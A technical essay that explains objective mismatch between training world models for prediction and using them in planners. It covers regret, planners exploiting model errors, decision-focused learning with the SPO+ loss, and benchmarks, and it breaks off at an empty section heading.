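# Training world models to be accurate where planners will use them

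## What a planner asks of a world model

A world model is a learned model that takes the current state of an environment and a proposed action, and predicts the next state and the reward, a number that scores the step. The state might be the joint angles of a robot arm, the positions of the cars around a vehicle, or a compressed code that a neural network extracts from camera images. A planner is any procedure that uses such a model to search for the action, plan or policy with the best predicted result. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative, because the planner chooses actions to serve an objective. Keeping the two separate can help engineers diagnose failures. If a robot drops a cup, they can replace one part and keep the other to help find out whether the model mispredicted the grip or the planner had the wrong objective.

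*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that models enter decisions. The most direct is a search that tries candidate action sequences in the model at decision time. A policy can also learn from trajectories that the model generates. It may then act without the model, though it can keep biases it learned from those trajectories. Developers can also use a model to test and rank policies that came from elsewhere.

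In all of these uses, someone first trains the model, usually to predict typical recorded data well. The planner then queries it about actions that may be quite unlike the recorded ones, and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes.

### Policies, values and likelihood

Write $s$ for the present state, $a$ for an action, $s'$ for the next state and $r(s,a)$ for the reward. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state:

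$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Summing over endless futures is impractical, so algorithms build values up one step at a time. One such step is a Bellman update, the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V(s') \,\big]$$

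Only some wrong predictions of the next state harm the planner. Suppose the next leg of a delivery van's trip has reward −4 and is equally likely to end in a street with value −6 or one with value −10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the update gives −4 + 0.9 × (−8) = −11.2. The world model supplies the probabilities of the next streets. If it replaces the first street with another that also has value −6, the result is still −11.2. If it predicts the −6 street with certainty, the result becomes −9.4, and the leg looks better than it is.

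Likelihood training, the usual way to fit a model, makes no such distinction. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the recorded transitions are as probable as possible under the model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, set this objective beside the one that the planner pursues over the next $T$ steps:

$$\text{training:}\;\; \max_{\theta} \sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\quad \text{control:}\;\; \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

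The reward appears only in the second expression. The first counts every recorded transition alike, whether or not any decision hangs on it.

Lambert and colleagues trace this division of labour to system identification, the older practice of fitting a model of a machine and then designing a controller for it. That practice assumes practically unlimited data and experiments that cover the whole range of states and actions. Under those assumptions, a model can be accurate everywhere and therefore serve any task. Modern systems learn from far fewer trials, and the trials cluster around whatever the behaviour policy (the policy that collected the data) happened to do, so large parts of the state-action space have no data.

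### Two delivery routes

A choice between two delivery routes shows that a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Route 1 actually costs 10 and route 2 costs 12. The dispatcher sees only the forecast costs and sends the van down the route with the lower one.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 12 | | | |
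| Forecast A | 11.5 | 11 | 3.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 9 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

Forecast A misses by 1.5 and by 1, so its squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Forecast B misses by 5 and by 3, which gives 25 + 9 = 34, more than ten times as much. Yet A puts the van on the dearer road and B does not. The last column is regret: the true result of the best choice minus the true result of the choice made with the model. With costs in place of rewards the sign turns round, and regret is the true cost of the chosen option minus the true cost of the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, write it as

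$$\text{regret}(\hat c, c) = c^{\top} w^{*}(\hat c) - c^{\top} w^{*}(c)$$

where $c$ is the vector of true costs, $\hat c$ the forecast, and $w^{*}(\cdot)$ the decision that is optimal for the costs in the bracket. For forecast A this is 12 − 10 = 2. Multiplying every number in a forecast by the same positive factor leaves its regret unchanged, because the ranking of the routes stays as it was. Squared error has no such indifference.

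The table shows a gap between what a model is trained to do, which is predict, and what it is used for, which is making good decisions. Lambert and colleagues called this gap objective mismatch. The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a buyer who may keep one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The forecasts (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) have the same squared error, but only the second leads the buyer to choose the wrong item.

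Accuracy still matters, since a perfect forecast has zero regret, as Mandi and colleagues point out. The conflict arises because real models always have some error left, and training can minimise it in only one metric. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) argues that the two aims are not inherently at odds. When costs enter the decision linearly, lowering mean squared error can be consistent with lowering expected regret, and the conflict comes from the components of the error that don't affect the decision. How much the mismatch matters then depends largely on whether the chosen family of models can represent the truth. If it cannot, as when fitting a straight line to a curve, Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, expects training on decisions to have the advantage. If it can, training on decisions may learn less efficiently than ordinary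 prediction, because the decision discards much of the information in the data. World models of cluttered physical scenes seem likely to fall under the first case, but no theorem settles this, so it has to be judged for each application.

### How a search finds the errors

With two routes, a forecast can get only one comparison wrong. A planner may compare thousands of candidates, which adds a second problem. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the planner can't tell which from the score. The more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates, so errors that are rare in the data can be common among the chosen plans. Exploitation is when the planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it, even though another plan is better in reality. The formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*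 (2026) similarly involves a model and an environment that rank two policies in opposite orders. Exploitation requires no intent, only a search and an imperfect model. In *World Models* (2018), an agent trained inside its own learned model of a video game found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs, which worked only because the model was wrong. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot's model predicted that grasps which missed a cube would pick it up. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), Tian, Wen and Li let a standard planner search for longer on released world models. On some tasks, the predicted cost kept falling while fewer of the plans worked in the simulator, although on some other tasks the longer search did no harm.

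*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or may act so that an inaccurate model's errors never affect it. A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a given planner will seek out the model's errors or avoid them.

### Safety checks inside a model

The same reasoning applies when a developer uses the model to decide whether a plan is safe. Using a model is attractive because the developer can try a dangerous manoeuvre without hurting anybody. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of this approach. It proposes building AI systems around a world model, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee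 holds relative to the world model, so if the model predicts a plan's consequences incorrectly, the plan can be harmful even when the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a hundred over a hundred steps, this guarantees only about 37%. The larger difficulty is measuring $\epsilon$. The bound needs an error rate that holds along the plan being checked, but a developer who uses recorded data measures the rate along the behaviour policy's paths. If the planner chose its plan partly because the model errs there, the measured rate is too low for that plan.

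The usual theoretical defence of likelihood training has the same gap. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version in which a model that is accurate on the behaviour policy's data gives reliable estimates of a new policy's return as long as the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy. But people run planners to improve on the behaviour policy, often by a lot.

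Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores computed from the model's predictions could flag the plans on which it is unreliable. The scores included the predicted cost and the distance of the predicted outcome from the training data. None reliably separated the plans that failed from those that worked. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked right, so the same predictions contain little information about which ones will fail.

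A model may also lack information needed for a safety check. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The model's internal state has lost track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner takes that path, and a delay in execution leaves no time to stop. They add that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in ways that determine which action is safe. A model trained only for its task may therefore omit any information that doesn't affect the reward, even if it matters for safety.

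Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such worries would rule out every safety method, because every method assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. The point is fair for a model that engineers wrote by hand and can inspect. It has less force for a trained black-box simulator, which they rate at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 that ranks approaches by the safety each would provide.

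### Removing errors or moving them

Decision-aware training weights or defines model error by its effect on the decisions made with the model. One approach, decision-focused learning, trains a predictor on the regret of the decisions its predictions lead to, or on a surrogate loss that replaces regret and has usable gradients, such as the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas. A second approach uses value-aware losses, which penalize a wrong next state only by the error it causes in predicted value. The ideal for these losses is value equivalence, where the model gives the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a stated set of policies and value functions. A third approach runs the plans that the planner selects, records what happens, and refits the model with those records included.

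All of these can improve decisions while leaving large errors in the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas show this in a small example with two roads whose costs vary nonlinearly with conditions. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so the decision-maker takes the wrong road over a wide range of conditions. Lines fitted to minimize regret match the data poorly, but they cross where the true costs cross and have zero regret on the training cases.

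Whether that is a success depends on how the model is used next. Forecast B led the dispatcher to the right road, but it can mislead the firm if a customer now offers a fixed fee of 8 for the delivery. Under forecast B, the trip costs 5 and earns a profit of 3, so the firm accepts, pays the true cost of 10 and loses 2. Under forecast A, which led the dispatcher to the wrong road, the cheapest trip costs 11, so the firm rightly declines. B's errors were there from the start, but they didn't affect the choice of road.

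Training on the planner's own choices seems better suited to removing errors, since it collects data where the planner actually went. For the robot whose world model predicted that its missed grasps would succeed, retraining on the planner's failed attempts made those false predictions much rarer. But the planner trains again on the corrected model and may find new errors, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* does not establish when exploitation returns. The question for each method is therefore whether it lowers the error that a planner can reach, or only the error for the decisions in the training loss. In the second case, a harder search or a different task could still expose the remaining errors.

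## Checking whether better predictions give better decisions

Objective mismatch does little harm in some projects, and changing a model's loss takes work, so a team should first check whether it has the problem. This requires a held-out set of recorded transitions and a way to run the planner, either on the machine itself or in a reliable simulator.

The team trains many copies of the model with different random seeds, network sizes or amounts of data. For each copy, it measures the prediction error on the held-out data and the average real reward over several episodes, always using the same planner. Then it plots reward against error. If lower error reliably comes with higher reward, ordinary work on prediction is probably still worthwhile. If copies with the same error get very different rewards, that error is a poor basis for choosing a model.

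A second plot tracks one model through training. The team saves a copy of the model after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and runs the planner with each copy. It then compares the copy that has the lowest validation error (error on held-out data) with the copy that earned the highest reward. Teams commonly keep the copy with the lowest validation error, so they lose reward if the other one earns much more. The highest of several hundred noisy scores is partly luck, though, so the team should run both copies again on fresh episodes.

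The relationship may also be weak because the reward varies too much between episodes for any pattern to show, or because the planner isn't good enough to benefit from a better model. To test the planner, the team can run it with the simulator in place of the learned model. If it still does badly, the planner needs improvement first.

### The cartpole and half-cheetah experiments

Lambert and colleagues made both plots in 2020, in the paper that introduced the term objective mismatch. They used two simulated tasks: cartpole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and half-cheetah, where a two-legged figure runs. For both they used PETS, an existing method whose neural networks predict a probability distribution over the next state. Its planner samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones around those, and repeats.

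"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, and compared each model's average reward over ten trials with its likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories, data that PETS had collected while learning, and data from the whole state-action space. On the expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with a lot of scatter. The trend was weaker on the PETS data, and there was no clear trend on the whole-space data.

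In system identification, a model must work with any later controller, so it makes sense to score likelihood over the whole space. PETS uses its model for one goal, so a whole-space test mostly measures accuracy in places its controller never visits. A model can do badly on that test and still balance the pole. The choice of validation data can therefore decide the result of the check.

Most projects shuffle transitions before measuring validation error, so a single outlier can dominate a batch. When Lambert and colleagues validated on unbroken stretches of trajectory instead, likelihood tracked reward more closely on both tasks. This makes sense because the planner compares whole trajectories.

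Lambert and colleagues plotted reward and error by training epoch for cartpole only, using 50 models of each network type. For the probabilistic networks trained on an even grid of states and actions, the reward peaked well before the validation error reached its lowest point. After 500 epochs, the reward had already begun to fall but the validation error was still slowly improving, so a team watching only the validation error would have kept training. Error on the data from PETS's own runs was a better warning because it began to rise before the reward fell. Lambert and colleagues found this encouraging and suggest that the mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks.

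In a separate cartpole run, the reward reached its maximum of about 180 while the prediction error was still falling, so the later gains in accuracy did not increase the reward. The team then kept the same models and moved the cart's target position. Control stayed good for targets near the old one but got worse further away, where the models had little data.

### Equal likelihood, unequal reward

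Scatter in a plot could be noise, so Lambert and colleagues also tried to build a model with a high likelihood but a low reward. They started from a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and a log-likelihood of 4.827 on its validation data. (A log-likelihood can be positive for continuous quantities because a probability density can exceed 1.) They then changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. To do this they used CMA-ES, a search method that samples random changes and moves towards the best-scoring ones. Lower reward improved the score, and any drop in likelihood incurred a large penalty.

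The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. Along the expert trajectory, the planner chose much the same actions with the altered model as with the original, except around step 25, where a small change in the parameters had a large effect on control.

A model can have a higher likelihood and still lead to worse decisions, because likelihood is an average over transitions. Suppose a model for a pole-balancing task is validated on 4,000 transitions and loses one unit of log-likelihood on each of ten of them. The average drops by only 0.0025, and a tiny improvement on the other transitions makes up for it. But if those ten transitions decide whether the pole stays up, the controller fails.

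The set of models with at least the original likelihood is

$$\Theta = \{\theta : \mathrm{LL}(\theta) \geq 4.827\}$$

and it contains models whose rewards differ by at least 78. Likelihood training aims for this set but has no preference for the part of it where control works. As Lambert and colleagues put it, the parameters with a low model loss fill a broader space than those that also achieve high reward.

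The experiment shows that such bad models exist, but not how often training produces them, because the search was designed to find one. Some evidence suggests that they also arise without an adversary. Lambert and colleagues found half-cheetah models from ordinary training that had similar likelihoods but earned extremely different rewards, and the planned actions didn't obviously explain the difference. A team therefore shouldn't choose between models on validation likelihood alone. Decision-aware training tries to steer, among models with similar likelihoods, towards those that control well.

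### Weighting data by distance from an expert trajectory

Lambert and colleagues proposed a simple remedy of this kind. It multiplies the loss on each transition by a weight that shrinks with distance from an expert trajectory:

$$\text{weighted loss} = \omega \cdot \ell(\hat y, y), \qquad \omega = c\, e^{-d^{*}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $d^{*}$ is the distance to the nearest point on the trajectory, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, a transition on the trajectory has a weight of 1 and one three units away has a weight of about 0.05.

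To test the weighting, they drew 25 million cartpole transitions uniformly from the state-action space and sorted them by distance from the 200 points of an expert trajectory. From these they made training sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions, some from a narrow band around the trajectory and others from almost the whole space. They compared PETS with and without the weights.

The weights improved the reward when the training set was small. A small set can't determine the dynamics everywhere, so it helps to focus the model's capacity on the states the controller will visit. This is consistent with another of their cartpole experiments, in which adding large amounts of irrelevant data from random movements slowed learning. With larger training sets, the weighted models' results varied more. There was probably also less to gain from weighting, because the data could support a decent fit over a wider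 area.

Performance also declined when the training data lay too near the expert trajectory. The planner samples randomly, so the cart never follows the trajectory exactly, and the planner needs accurate predictions of how to get back. A model trained only on a narrow band around the trajectory has no data outside that band. The loss was low on the trajectory, but large errors remained a short distance away, in states the controller could easily reach. This is an early case of decision-aware training leaving errors in places that the loss hardly counts. The result doesn't show how much of the damage comes from where the errors are. Measuring that would take an experiment that moves a fixed total of error between parts of the state.

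A more basic problem is that computing $d^{*}$ requires already having a near-optimal trajectory, and finding one is usually the reason for building the model. Lambert and colleagues suggest estimating the trajectory and the weights together, in repeated rounds. That might work, but an early model may overrate a bad trajectory, and the weights would then concentrate training around it. Testing each proposed trajectory in the real environment would help catch this.

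Weighting by reward needs no expert, since the reward of each state is already available. Lambert and colleagues doubted it would work well. If the reward measures closeness to a target, states near the target get most of the weight and states along the route to it get little.

### Where accuracy does track performance

The cartpole networks were tiny by current standards. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They fine-tuned copies of it on 10 of those tasks and 10 new ones. The fine-tuning data came from sources that differed in who or what chose the actions, and each source supplied 50 episodes per task. One copy learned from all the sources together.

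To measure prediction, they compared the model's predicted video with the real video, using a standard image measure in decibels. They report the gain over repeating the last frame, so a negative number means the model did worse than a still picture. To measure decisions, they ran a planner with each copy and scaled its score from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuning data | New tasks: prediction gain (dB) | New tasks: planning score | Familiar tasks: prediction gain (dB) | Familiar tasks: planning score |
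|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 | 4.24 | 0.256 |
| No actions taken | 0.66 | 0.163 | 5.30 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 | 5.17 | 0.286 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 0.362 | 5.21 | 0.355 |
| Curiosity | 3.00 | 0.325 | 5.24 | 0.332 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 | 5.05 | 0.384 |
| All of these | 4.02 | 0.390 | 5.09 | 0.308 |

("Curiosity" means that a planner chose actions for which the model's own warning signals were high.)

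Across the six fine-tuned copies, better prediction went with better planning on the new tasks (rank correlation about 0.9, calculated from the table) but not on the familiar ones (about −0.1). One likely reason is that the copies differ by only 0.25 dB on the familiar tasks, compared with more than 3 dB on the new ones. Large improvements in a poor model seem to help the planner, but small differences between decent models are little help in predicting which will plan better. Wei and colleagues similarly mention research in which further gains in accuracy improve a policy's performance less and less.

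The copy with no fine-tuning doesn't fit the pattern. Its predictions on the new tasks were far worse than a still picture, yet it scored higher than two of the fine-tuned copies. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so the score depends on that policy as well as on the model. Fine-tuning on episodes with random actions or no actions may have made the starting policy worse. The scores also come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them may not mean much.

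Here too, which copy predicted better depended on the test data. On recordings of expert behaviour, the copy tuned on expert data scored 2.64 dB and the copy tuned on human play scored 2.20 dB, where higher is better. On recordings of human play, they scored 3.04 dB and 5.58 dB respectively. Both copies had the same planning score, 0.362.

Hansen and Wang also report an absolute correlation of about 0.80 between their warning signals and the quality of the predicted video. This shows that the signals can be used to find poor predictions, but it isn't evidence that better predictions give better decisions.

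### Benchmarks that score the decision

According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), the field has no widely accepted metric for world models used in robotics. Some recent benchmarks measure video quality and usefulness separately. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of physical environments. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, report that WorldArena's ranking by visual quality did not match its ranking by usefulness for generating training data, judging policies and planning. They also report that video quality did not reliably predict task success in RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos into robot actions and tests whether those actions complete the task.

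Reka's *WorldModelGym*, from the AI company Reka, tests the choice more directly. It gives the model a short history of real observations and five action sequences, four of which look alike and one of which is random. The model predicts the total reward of each, and a fixed rule picks the highest. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, so it can calculate a normalized regret:

$$\frac{\text{best real reward} - \text{real reward of the pick}}{\text{best real reward} - \text{real reward of the random sequence}}$$

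In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences earn actual rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, the last from the random sequence. A model that picks the second-best sequence still has a regret of (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or about 0.59. The benchmark has more than 100 tracks and reports the error in predicted reward separately, so it can show when a model chose well by luck.

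Another version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* replaces the list of options with a frozen policy, which acts in the real environment but receives only the model's predicted frames. The score is the share of its usual reward that the policy keeps. Reka leaves out a planner because planning success depends on both the model's accuracy and the planner's ability to exploit the model's errors. Leaving it out makes models easier to compare, but a team that intends to use a planner also needs to know about exploitation. A model can rank five prepared sequences correctly and still badly overrate one that a search would find among thousands.

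Yu and colleagues propose measuring this with an exploitability gap:

$$\text{gap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy found by optimizing inside the model, $\hat J$ is the return the model predicts for it, and $J$ is the return it really earns. Suppose the model predicts 90 for the new policy, which really earns 60, while the old policy earned 50. The new policy is an improvement of 10, and a paper that reported only real performance would look like a success. The gap of 30 shows that the model was badly wrong about the policy it recommended. A gap doesn't prove exploitation by itself, since a model that adds 30 to every policy's return would still choose correctly. It is more informative next to the model's error on policies that nobody optimized against it.

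Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty papers likely to make claims about decisions. Many reported only how well the model reproduced recorded video and how well the final policy performed. About a dozen tested whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. These counts are approximate because they come from the survey's tables of metrics, without a full audit of every appendix.

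Running these tests in full is expensive on real robots. Yu and colleagues suggest at least trying different actions from the same starting position, checking whether the model correctly ranks three to five policies of clearly different strength, and executing the plans it scores highest to see whether they succeed. In a simulator, a team can also execute the current plan after each step of the search to see whether actual results keep improving along with the predicted ones.

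## Training a forecast for a single decision

Much of the theory of decision-aware training comes from a setting simpler than planning, in which someone makes one decision and no later decision depends on it. A model uses whatever is known beforehand to forecast the quantities that determine which option is best. For a delivery firm, these might be the travel times of a city's roads, given the hour and the weather. A solver, a program that finds the best option under given constraints, then picks the fastest route. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimize. The forecasting model corresponds to the world model, and the solver to the planner.

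Most of this work assumes that only the costs are uncertain. If the constraints also depended on the forecast, the solver could choose an option that turns out to be impossible. According to the survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, the learning problem isn't yet well defined in that case, unless there is a way to repair the decision afterwards.

### Why regret gives no gradient

Decision-focused learning would ideally minimize regret directly. But models usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and this works only if the loss has a slope.

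Regret has no useful gradient. Forecast A predicted costs of 11.5 and 11 for the two delivery routes, whose actual costs were 10 and 12, so the van took route 2 and the regret was 2. If the forecast for route 1 falls to 11.4 or 11.1, the van still takes route 2 and the regret stays at 2. Once that forecast falls below 11, the van switches to route 1 and the regret drops to 0. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at it.

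The chain rule shows where the problem lies. For a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d w^{*}(\hat c)} \cdot \frac{d w^{*}(\hat c)}{d\hat c} \cdot \frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}$$

The middle factor measures how much the chosen decision changes when the forecast changes. Many routing and allocation problems are linear programs, meaning that their costs and constraints are linear, and a linear program has a best solution at a corner of its feasible region. There are finitely many corners, so a small change in the forecast almost always leaves the solver at the same one. The middle factor is then zero, and training stops even if the forecast is still poor.

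Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that sorting cases into two classes is a special case of this problem, where regret is the number of mistakes. Minimizing that number can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. A practical method therefore has to replace either the regret or the solver with something easier.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the regret. Their SPO+ loss is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex in the forecast, so it has no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. Let $S$ be the set of feasible decisions, $w^{*}(c)$ the best decision under the true costs and $z^{*}(c)$ what that decision costs. Then

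$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^{\top} w \;+\; 2\hat c^{\top} w^{*}(c) \;-\; z^{*}(c)$$

With two routes, the maximum is just the larger entry of $c - 2\hat c$, and $w^{*}(c)$ is route 1.

| | Forecast A: (11.5, 11) | Forecast B: (5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $c - 2\hat c$ | (−13, −10) | (0, −6) |
| Larger entry | −10 | 0 |
| Plus twice the forecast for route 1 | 23 | 10 |
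| Minus the true cost of route 1 | −10 | −10 |
| SPO+ loss | 3 | 0 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

SPO+ therefore ranks forecast B above forecast A, whereas squared error ranks it below.

The formula comes from rewriting the regret and then loosening it in three steps. For any number $\alpha$,

$$\text{regret} = \max_{w \in W^{*}(\hat c)} (c - \alpha \hat c)^{\top} w + \alpha z^{*}(\hat c) - z^{*}(c)$$

where $W^{*}(\hat c)$ contains the decisions that look best under the forecast. They all have the same forecast cost, so the terms with $\alpha$ cancel. First, Elmachtoub and Grigas let $w$ range over every feasible decision, which can only raise the maximum. They prove that this loses nothing when the best $\alpha$ is used for each case. Next, they fix $\alpha$ at 2 for all cases. Finally, they replace $z^{*}(\hat c)$, the forecast cost of the decision that looks best, with the forecast cost of the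 decision that really is best. For forecast A, the first two steps give −10 + 22 − 10 = 2, which is exactly the regret. The last step replaces the 22 with 23 and accounts for the extra 1.

Elmachtoub and Grigas justify that last replacement by noting that it changes little if the forecast is close to the truth. This justification is weaker for a model that can't get close.

When route 1 is really the cheaper one, the two-route formula simplifies to

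$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max\big(0,\; (c_2 - c_1) - 2(\hat c_2 - \hat c_1)\big)$$

The true gap is 2, so the loss is zero only if the forecast for route 2 is at least 1 higher than the forecast for route 1. A forecast of (10, 10.5) leads to the right route with no regret, but still has a loss of 1. Training with SPO+ therefore builds in a safety margin. In the classification case, SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, which support vector machines use for the same purpose.

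A subgradient (a slope that also exists at the kinks of a convex function) is easy to compute:

$$2\big(w^{*}(c) - w^{*}(2\hat c - c)\big)$$

It takes one solver call per training case, with the costs set to $2\hat c - c$. These costs equal $\hat c - (c - \hat c)$, so the solver looks for a decision that has a low forecast cost and whose true cost the forecast underestimates. This is close to a search for exploitable errors. Training then raises the forecast cost of the decision the solver returns and lowers that of the truly best decision.

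For forecast A, $2\hat c - c$ is (13, 10), so the solver returns route 2 and the subgradient is (2, −2). If training adjusts the two forecast values directly with a step size of 0.25, the first step moves them from (11.5, 11) to (11, 11.5), which already reverses the choice of route. The second step moves them to (10.5, 12), where the loss is zero.

### Right choices with wrong costs

Each of those steps moved half a unit from one forecast to the other, so their sum stayed at 22.5. The steps don't change the sum because adding the same amount $k$ to both forecasts lowers the first term of the formula by $2k$ and raises the second by $2k$, which leaves the loss unchanged.

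A forecast of (105, 109) therefore has zero loss, like (5, 9). If training starts from forecasts of 50 and 49, two steps of the same size take them to 49 and 50, where the loss reaches zero and learning stops. The van takes the right road, but the firm has budgeted 49 for a trip that costs 10.

In larger problems too, the SPO+ loss stays the same when a change to the forecast adds equally to the total of every feasible option. In their experiments, Elmachtoub and Grigas use a five-by-five grid of junctions that a traveller crosses from corner to corner, going only south or east. Every path has eight edges, so adding 1 to the forecast for each of the 40 edges raises every total by 8 and doesn't change the loss. On a map where some routes use more roads than others, the same addition would raise the totals of longer routes more, and the loss could change.

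*Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example with a different loss. The task is to pick whichever of two agents has the lower disutility, and agent A is the right choice. If the loss is the forecast for A minus the forecast for B, gradient descent drives A's forecast towards minus infinity and B's towards plus infinity, so the choice is always right but the forecasts are meaningless as estimates of disutility.

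Varied data correct part of this. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret if the following conditions hold:

- the costs vary continuously over all possible values
- their distribution is symmetric about its mean
- the mean costs have a single best decision
- there is more than one feasible decision.

By their theorem, the mean cost vector is then the only minimizer. This can't be strictly true for the two routes, because adding the same constant to both mean costs doesn't change the loss. With enough data, the model will learn how much more route 2 costs than route 1 on average, but it will never learn the cost of either one.

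The symmetry condition matters in practice. Suppose route 1 costs 1 less than route 2 on 60% of days, but a jam makes it cost 10 more on the other 40%, and nobody can predict which days will have jams. On average route 1 costs 3.4 more, so the van should always take route 2. SPO+ is minimized by a forecast that route 1 will cost 0.5 less, so the van would take route 1 every day, including the days with jams. A forecast trained with least squares would predict the average difference, and the van would correctly take route 2. Costs that are usually ordinary but occasionally very high are skewed in the same way, so anyone who uses SPO+ on them should compare it with plain regression.

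Adding squared error to the decision loss is a simple way to recover the lost cost level. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest this combination when the fitted lines look strange. Any positive weight on squared error makes (10, 12) score better than (5, 9), although both lead to the same road. When the model can't fit every case, the weight determines which kind of error remains. If anyone will read the forecast as an actual cost, for instance in a budget or a safety check, some weight on squared error seems worth a small loss in decision quality.

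### Smoothing the solver

Another approach keeps the regret and changes the solver during training. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) worked with quadratic problems, where the best decision shifts gradually as the forecast changes, and differentiated through the solution. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe carried the idea over to linear programs by adding a small quadratic term to the objective. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, write the smoothed problem as

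$$\min_{w}\; \hat c^{\top} w + \mu \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

subject to the original constraints. The smoothing applies only in training. When the system makes real decisions, it solves the original problem.

With two routes, the extra term makes it attractive to split the deliveries between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share that goes by route 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat c_2 - \hat c_1}{4\mu}$$

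with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For forecast A and $\mu = 1$, the share is 0.375. A small cut in the forecast for route 1 raises that share and lowers the regret, so gradient descent has a direction to follow. For $\mu = 0.1$, the formula gives −0.75, the share is 0, and the slope has disappeared again. It exists only while the two forecasts differ by less than $2\mu$.

A larger $\mu$ would restore the slope, but it would train the model for a different problem, one where splitting deliveries is a good idea. Engineers therefore keep $\mu$ small. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues argue that a small $\mu$ generally fails to restore the slope, because it rounds off the jumps in regret but leaves the regret mostly flat. They recommend minimizing a surrogate loss such as SPO+ even when a differentiable solver is available. In their experiments, this gave lower regret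 on unseen cases than minimizing the smoothed regret directly.

They also compare SPO+ with a contrastive loss, which is the forecast cost of the truly best decision minus the forecast cost of the chosen one. This loss is 11.5 − 11 = 0.5 for forecast A, and it reaches zero as soon as the choice is right. A model could therefore stop learning at (10, 10.01), where a tiny disturbance would reverse the decision. They prove that when the best decision is unique, forecasts trained to zero gradient with SPO+ tolerate larger disturbances because of the margin.

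### Perturbing the forecast

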